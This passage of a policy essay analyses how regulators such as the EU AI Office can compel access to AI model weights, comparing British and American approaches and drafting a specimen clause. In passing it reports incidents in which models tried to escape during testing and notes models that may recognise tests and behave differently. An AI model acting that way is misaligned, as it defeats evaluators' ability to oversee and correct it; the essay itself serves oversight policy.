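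Regnier mentioned evaluation, but headlines focused on the threat of losing the European market. As in the Volkswagen case, the Commission would not need to explain how the product worked internally, because it could use incident reports and the victims' records as evidence. It would still have to show that a measure as drastic as a recall was proportionate, and European businesses that rely on these models would object loudly. Developers therefore had reason to doubt that a recall was close.

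Developers acted soon after the Commission's remark, but it was one of several pressures on them, and probably not the main one. That weekend the heads of several leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to strengthen their safety efforts. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed further cases of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal system for reporting incidents faster. The other pressures included a call for the joint effort from Anthropic's chief executive, public concern from current and former employees, and the RubyGems findings, which had just embarrassed OpenAI.

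### No known access decision by December

In October the European Commission sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Office wanted to know how the companies contain and test their models, and whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. The US Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents from both companies that month (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*), so an ordinary power to demand documents was evidently enough for it to begin.

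The EU's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, its members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and whether future models could still be monitored. The panel could have then issued a qualified alert, but none has become public.

The clearest evidence on the access power comes from early December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the spokesperson was right, the Commission had not yet made an access decision against either company. No report mentions one against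 any other developer, although the Commission could have kept it confidential.

The Office has not demanded weights, but that means little here because logs and test plans would explain the escapes better. It might have learned something from access to the models, for example by running them through a similar test to see whether they tried to escape again. It may still seek that access once it has assessed the developers' replies.

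A legal dispute could also delay an evaluation. The Act exempts research, and lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers incidents during internal testing. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of this question. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might still count as failures to assess risk. The SME Alliance adds that a model involved in the Hugging Face breach was already on sale in Europe, which would make it harder for OpenAI to rely on the exemption for that model. If the exemption did apply, the Office could lose its grounds for demanding access to an experimental model.

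### Access by invitation in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, and it got access earlier than the EU did. In 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Developers had reasons to agree, because the institute's specialists could find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards that a company had missed, and the company could tell customers and politicians that a government had tested its model.

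This suggests that technical skill can give a regulator influence. Developers have more reason to open their models to an office that can test them well, because they get something in return. The AI Office's limited technical capacity may therefore make developers less willing to grant access voluntarily, as well as making its formal power harder to use.

But developers can refuse or delay voluntary access. Leading companies agreed at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to let governments test new models before release, but Politico reported the following April that several had not yet done so. Voluntary access is least reliable when a developer has something to hide, which is when a regulator needs it most. The British example is a reason to build up the AI Office's skills while keeping its legal power.

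### American control over releases

The US government got quicker results than either the EU or Britain. After the June order, Anthropic withdrew two models within days at most, and restored them only when the government allowed it. According to DW, OpenAI also delayed GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to on national-security grounds. In both cases, officials controlled whether the company could supply its product and did not need to obtain or interpret the weights.

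The EU cannot fully copy the American approach, because Washington has authority over companies based in the United States, including what they supply abroad, while the Commission can only restrict what they offer in Europe. The American approach also has drawbacks. The June order stopped legitimate customers from using the models, and Lawfare describes the overall result as a licensing system in practice, although Congress had not created one.

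The order exposed a weakness in the EU's access power that more staff would not fix. If the Commission demanded Mythos's weights while Washington barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to the model, Anthropic would have to break either American or European law. On-site access might not solve the problem, because European officials using Anthropic's computers would still be foreign nationals. A fine under Article 101 requires intent or negligence, and Anthropic could argue that obeying its own government's order was neither.

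The American government objected to foreigners sending questions to Mythos, so it would surely object more strongly to an EU office holding a copy of the model. The Commission's threat to demand weights from an American developer is therefore credible only if Washington is likely to tolerate the demand. American objections could also affect Britain's voluntary access, since the June order covered foreign nationals in general.

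### How the four explanations fared

| Explanation | What it predicted | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political signal | Officials would talk about the power but not use it | They invoked access in May and June, and no access decision is known |
| Reserve power | Officials would start with milder tools while they prepared | They sent requests for information, judged the first documents insufficient and asked for more |
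| Deterrent | Developers would report problems before outsiders found them | OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach but not the RubyGems incident |
| Leverage | Developers would make concessions to keep their weights | Anthropic gave ENISA limited access, with no known threat to its weights |

The lack of an access decision doesn't yet distinguish between the first two explanations, but the way officials escalated slightly favours the reserve explanation. The office asked for documents and read them, whereas an office interested only in appearances could have announced a demand for weights straight after the Hugging Face breach, when public attention was highest.

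The Mythos talks support a weaker version of the leverage argument, in which the prospect of compulsory access of any kind encouraged a developer to offer some access voluntarily. They do not show that threatening to take weights adds any leverage. The American order and the recall remark both suggest that control over sales is the stronger threat, but only the order clearly changed what a developer did.

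The planned investigations should be a better test, because the Office will have good reason to demand access if OpenAI's or Anthropic's replies leave an important question about a model's behaviour unanswered.

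## How to draft an access power when capacity is short

If the Commission opens those investigations and demands access to a model, it will rely on an article that does not mention weights and sets no conditions for holding them. Legislators still writing such powers can word them to account for the capacity gap. Several of them are in the US Congress, where three major bills on advanced AI were under discussion by early December 2026.

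### Access clauses already written

Under Article 74(13) of the AI Act, a national authority may see a high-risk system's source code only if it makes a reasoned request and needs the code to assess whether the system complies. Tests, audits and checks of the developer's documents must also "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

Article 92(3), on general-purpose models, has no such last-resort rule, so once the Commission has opened an evaluation, it can ask for weights without trying an API first. The same legislators wrote both articles, so the Commission can argue in court that they left the rule out of Article 92 on purpose.

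American proposals differ mainly in who would do the testing and where. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, proposed by US senators Hawley and Blumenthal (2025), would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers would have to hand over "on request" whatever the programme needed, which could include code, training data and weights. The department would not have to open a case against a developer or give reasons. A developer that refused could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day.

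The senators' choice of the Department of Energy would close part of the capacity gap. The department's laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and already guard nuclear secrets, so it would have somewhere secure to keep the weights, but it would still have to find people who could interpret them.

The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside AI companies. Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the bill in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the evaluators would test models before a company released them or used them internally, and the commerce secretary could block a release.

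Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. However, the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. That sequence makes some sense for an agency that is short of capacity. It could recruit evaluators before developers had a chance to see it fail, and the emergency power would cover the worst cases in the meantime.

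The other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, leave the testing to independent organisations. A July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026), since revised, would have required the government to revoke an organisation's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An evaluator would therefore have had to keep up with the models to keep its licence. The EU requires expertise when it appoints an expert, but its grounds for ending an appointment do not explicitly include outdated methods.

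Some politicians want evaluators to stay inside AI companies permanently. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside these companies one of the most promising suggestions, and he introduced the MONITOR Act a few months later. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside leading developers. That would go further than current EU rules, which tie access to the evaluation of a particular model.

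### What the industry asked for

In April 2026 CCIA Europe (2026), the European branch of a technology trade association, objected that the Commission's draft of the implementing regulation gave officials "unlimited" access to models. It also said that giving them the same access as a developer's employees would set a dangerous precedent. The final regulation met some of its requests.

| What CCIA Europe wanted | What the final regulation provides | Result |
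|---|---|---|
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, instead of 14 days | At least 21 days | Partly met |
| Access to the model only as a last resort, preferably through an API | Access "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", in no set order | Mostly refused |
| No power to switch off logging | Logging off only as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require | Partly met |
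| A formal way to object to an expert | Written observations, with a high bar for dismissal | Mostly met |
| Compulsory security standards for experts, and deletion of data afterwards | A security assessment before appointment, and the Act's own rules on security and deletion | Mostly met |
| A say in how officials receive live data through an API | The Commission may invite the developer's proposals | Partly met |
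| No interim measures against models | Interim measures in urgent cases | Refused |

The Commission gave way mainly on procedure and kept the depth of access it wanted. Other respondents may have made the same requests, so the changes cannot be attributed to CCIA Europe alone. A wrong cross-reference suggests that the rules on experts were changed late. The paragraph on dismissing experts cites developers' observations "pursuant to paragraph 4", but those observations are in paragraph 5. The Commission probably inserted a paragraph shortly before adoption, perhaps the one that applies the Act's security and deletion rules to experts.

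CCIA Europe's strongest point was about logging. Developers keep logs partly to catch intruders, and the Act requires developers to protect models with systemic risk. If officials had every log switched off, a thief could copy the weights unnoticed during that time. CCIA Europe suggested controlled test environments that leave the logs running.

Its argument for a last-resort rule is weaker. It relied on the rules that authorities must ask for information first and may request only strictly necessary data. But the first rule applies only to compliance evaluations, and strictly necessary data may well include weights if API access is not enough to answer the question.

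### A fixed order or a free choice

A last-resort rule protects trade secrets and makes a demand for weights easier to defend in court, since officials can show that milder methods failed. But it also lets the developer delay. If officials must first try documents, API access and an unrestricted version of the model, a developer that disputes each step for three months delays the demand for weights by nine months, and may have replaced the model by then.

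Whether a fixed order strengthens the threat depends on how quickly officials can work through it. Suppose a court would uphold an immediate demand for on-site access to weights 40% of the time, and 80% of the time if officials had tried everything else first. If half the models under investigation had left the market before officials reached the weights, the chance of winning access while it still mattered would be:

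0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The regulator would have done no better than if it had demanded the weights immediately. If it worked faster and only a fifth of the models were gone, its chance would rise to 64%.

Requiring officials to test a model through an API before they can demand its weights does little to weaken deterrence, because repeated API tests probably deter more false reporting than the threat of examining weights does. The requirement does most harm where a model may recognise tests and behave differently, because officials would have to spend months on tests they distrust before they could examine the weights.

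The best compromise is to limit officials to the least intrusive form of access that is likely to work. To demand weights, for example, they would have to explain why API access would not be enough to answer their question, but they would not have to try it first. A developer that missed a deadline would lose the right to insist on a less intrusive form.

### Custody or on-site access

For a small regulator, on-site access is cheaper than custody, easier to defend in court and, as in the earlier bargaining example, more credible as a threat. A regulator that rules out custody loses some leverage, but only from a threat that developers had reason to doubt.

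On-site access costs the regulator some independence because the developer controls the machines and could supply a weaker model or copy the test questions. Clauses on on-site access should therefore cover the hosting infrastructure as well as the weights, and let officials compute the hash of the file they are examining. They should also let the developer keep the logs it needs, of who connects to its systems and how much data leaves them, but not logs of what the evaluators ask.

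Permanent teams inside companies would know the models better and could test each new one before release, but they would need many staff. Four officials at each of ten developers would be 40 people, about as many as work in the AI Office's whole AI Safety unit. Officials who spend years in a company's offices may come to share its view of what is safe, so a regulator would have to rotate them, which would take still more people.

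In the EU, a permanent right for hired experts would also conflict with the Microsoft judgment, in which the court objected to a trustee with its own investigative powers and no time limit. Teams that come to answer a particular question and then leave would avoid both problems. The Huawei centre shows what a permanent team can find, but it had several dozen people for one company.

### Keeping old models

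A duty to preserve weights is one of the most important omissions from the implementing regulation, at least for a regulator that expects to become more capable. It would deter developers from deleting a model before anyone could examine it.

The storage is cheap. At a typical cloud price of around €20 a terabyte per month, keeping a file the size of Kimi K3 for five years would cost about €3,400. High-security storage would cost more, and the developer would also have to keep the code and settings needed to run the model. Every extra copy adds to the risk of theft, but none would go to the regulator, so a court would probably consider the duty proportionate.

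A developer could also file a hash of each model with the regulator on release. The regulator would need almost no staff to store these short strings, and could use them years later to check that the developer had handed over the right file. A hash reveals nothing about how the model works, so the developer would have little reason to object.

The Commission probably cannot impose a general duty of this kind by itself. An implementing regulation cannot extend its parent act, as CCIA Europe pointed out when it objected to interim measures. But the Commission sets the "conditions" of access in each decision, and it could argue that these include keeping the model intact until the evaluation ends. A duty to keep it for longer would need an amendment to the Act.

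### Paying for evaluators

Funding evaluators increases both deterrence and leverage, because developers can see that the regulator can carry out its threat. It also helps in court, where the regulator may have to show that access would achieve something. The difficulty is deciding who should pay for the evaluators.

Anthropic's draft bill for Congress would let developers pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The July FRONTIER Act text similarly let developers pay auditors but barred either from having a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose an evaluator known for leniency, and an evaluator could still be hoping for next year's contract.

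Pollution auditors in the Gujarat experiment became far more honest under a scheme that included central payment, which is a good argument for a common fund. An AI regulator could collect fees from all large developers and choose the evaluators itself. For the hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a fee of 0.01% would raise €2 million a year. That is more than three times the average annual value of the EU's contract for assessing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

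A fee gives developers something new to challenge. Legislators should put the rate, or the method for calculating it, in the law itself to avoid the mistake that led to the annulment of the Commission's fee decisions under the Digital Services Act. They should also reserve the money for evaluations, since a finance ministry short of money might otherwise spend it on something else. A reserved fund may be too small in a year with several incidents, so the regulator would still need an ordinary budget.

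### Security before custody

Article 78 already requires authorities to protect the data they hold, but it does not require them to prove they can before they receive it. CCIA Europe wanted a fuller security rule modelled on the EU's data protection law. A stricter option would bar the regulator from taking weights until an outside body, such as a national cybersecurity agency, had inspected and approved the regulator's storage.

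This condition would make a demand for custody much easier to defend, since the risk of a leak is the developer's best argument against it. It would also make an unprepared regulator's threat of custody worthless, because the developer could ask to see the approval. Legislators would give up that bluff for a power that works once they have paid for the storage. That seems a good trade given how much damage a stolen model could do, and it would hardly affect deterrence as long as on-site access remained available.

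The developer could still cause delay by disputing every detail of the approval. One remedy is to let the security body's decision stand unless it contains an obvious error. The regulator should also have to report any unauthorised access to its copy. Obernolte's bill would have treated such access to a developer's weights as a "critical safety incident", and theft from a government computer would be no less serious.

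### Treating refusal as evidence

A regulator that lacks skilled staff can shift some of the work to the developer by drawing an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence a party refuses to provide would have been unfavourable to it. If a developer refused to let officials test whether its model could help make a weapon, the regulator could assume that the model could do so and require stronger safeguards. The developer could avoid this by allowing the tests or by proving that the model could not help make a weapon.

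EU law already uses this idea. In anti-dumping cases, which concern imports sold at unfairly low prices, the European Commission may decide on the "facts available" when a company withholds necessary information. Under the Commission's implementing regulation, if a company does not identify its business secrets when asked, the Commission may also treat the documents as containing none. The regulation has no similar rule for a company that refuses to open a model.

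Of the options here, this one would probably add the most leverage for the least money. The regulator would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, and it would not have to understand the weights. American agencies did something similar with Volkswagen, which had to explain its emissions before it could sell its new diesels. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill is harsher, since it would keep a developer that refused access off the market whatever its reason.

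An adverse inference would deter a dishonest developer from refusing, but it could also punish an honest one. A company might refuse because it feared a leak or because its own government had forbidden access, as in the American order over Mythos. A refusal for either reason would not be evidence about the model, but the risk would remain unchecked. The inference should therefore support protective measures and not a finding of guilt. It should also apply only if the original demand was lawful. Otherwise, the regulator could make an excessive demand and treat the refusal as evidence.

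Under EU case law, the Commission cannot force a company to admit an infringement, but it can require the company to hand over existing documents. Model weights already exist when the Commission asks for them, so the protection against self-incrimination would probably not cover them. A fine based only on a company's silence would be much riskier for the Commission.

### Public reporting and a review date

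Public reports would let one successful evaluation influence the whole industry and help a regulator stake its reputation in negotiations. But a regulator that had never demanded access would have to say so publicly, and if it did so several times in a row, developers would conclude that they need not worry.

I would still require the regulator to report publicly on its use of the power. Large developers already know a lot about what the regulator does, so secrecy mostly misleads the public. There are so few developers that even totals could identify the company under investigation, so the report should wait until the evaluation has closed. It could give the type of access, the cost and whether officials answered their question, without disclosing how they tested the model.

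The main objection to a reserve power is that nobody ever has to show progress, and a review date would answer it. The AI Act, as adopted, required the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources. It included no rule for what would happen to an unused power. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's firmer rule, their testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

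If the whole power had an expiry date, it would weaken as that date approached. A developer that concealed a result a year before expiry might only need to hold out until then, and could spend the year lobbying against renewal. It would be better to let only the right to take a copy of the weights expire. The regulator would then have a reason to build secure storage, and developers could not escape on-site examination by waiting.

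### A specimen clause

The author wrote the following clause for a regulator that has few technical staff but can hire more. It is not taken from any existing law.

1. The regulator may require a developer to give access to a model, including its weights, in order to answer a written question about a risk or suspected breach. It shall name the team that will do the work.
2. The regulator shall choose the least intrusive access that it reasonably expects to answer the question. If the developer misses a deadline, the regulator may move to a more intrusive form.
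3. The team shall examine weights on the developer's systems. The developer may record connections and data leaving those systems, but not the content of the tests.
4. The regulator may take a copy only if the developer's systems cannot support a reliable test and an independent security body has approved the regulator's storage within the past year. It shall delete the copy when the evaluation ends.
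5. The developer shall file a hash of each model it releases. It shall keep the model in working order for five years after withdrawing it, and until any open investigation has ended.
6. If a developer refuses lawful access after a written warning, the regulator may presume, when it decides on protective measures, that the model poses the risk in question. The developer may rebut the presumption. The regulator may fine the refusal itself, but may not treat it as proof of another breach.
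7. Large developers shall pay an annual fee of 0.01% of turnover into a fund that the regulator may spend only on evaluations.
8. Within six months of closing an evaluation, the regulator shall publish the type of access, the cost and whether it answered its question.
9. Line 4 expires after five years unless the legislature renews it.

Line 1 mentions weights to avoid disputes over whether they count as a "technical means". Requiring a written question and a named team stops officials from demanding weights they have no plan to study. The developer will learn something from the question about what officials suspect, but if it then alters the model, the weights will no longer match the hash in line 5.

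The words "reasonably expects" in line 2 set a standard close to the one the General Court applied to Meta. A judge would ask whether the regulator's choice of access made sense when it was made, even if a less intrusive test later turned out to be enough. The second sentence discourages stalling, although the access would still have to be proportionate.

Line 3 keeps the logs that would reveal a theft and protects the test questions. Neither it nor any other domestic clause can overcome a foreign government's ban on access.

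Line 4 reserves custody of the weights for unusual cases, such as when officials suspect that the developer's servers are interfering with the test and can trust only their own machine. Yearly approval matters because storage may become less secure over time.

The five years in line 5 match the basic period in which the Commission can impose a fine. "In working order" obliges the developer to keep the code as well, since the weights alone would be of little use. Line 5 leaves out models that a company uses only internally, because developers produce many experimental versions and keeping all of them would be a much heavier duty. Some of the summer's incidents did happen during internal testing, so a legislature worried about internal use could add the internal models that a developer runs as agents with internet access.

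Under line 6, a developer that refuses access may have to add safeguards or restrict its product, but officials must still prove any other breach. The word "lawful" lets the developer challenge the demand first. A court could suspend the presumption while it hears the challenge, and the regulator would then need other evidence of danger to act at once.

Line 7 sets the rate in the law to avoid a dispute over who may choose it. The rate shown is only an example, and a legislature would have to define "large" to keep the fee from falling on start-ups and universities. Line 8 covers failures as well as successes because a regulator that reported only successes would soon lose credibility with people who had watched it work.

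Under line 9, anyone who wants the regulator to keep the right to take copies must justify renewing it. That should be easy if the regulator has built secure storage and found a test that needs it. Otherwise the right lapses, and the regulator keeps every form of access it can use.
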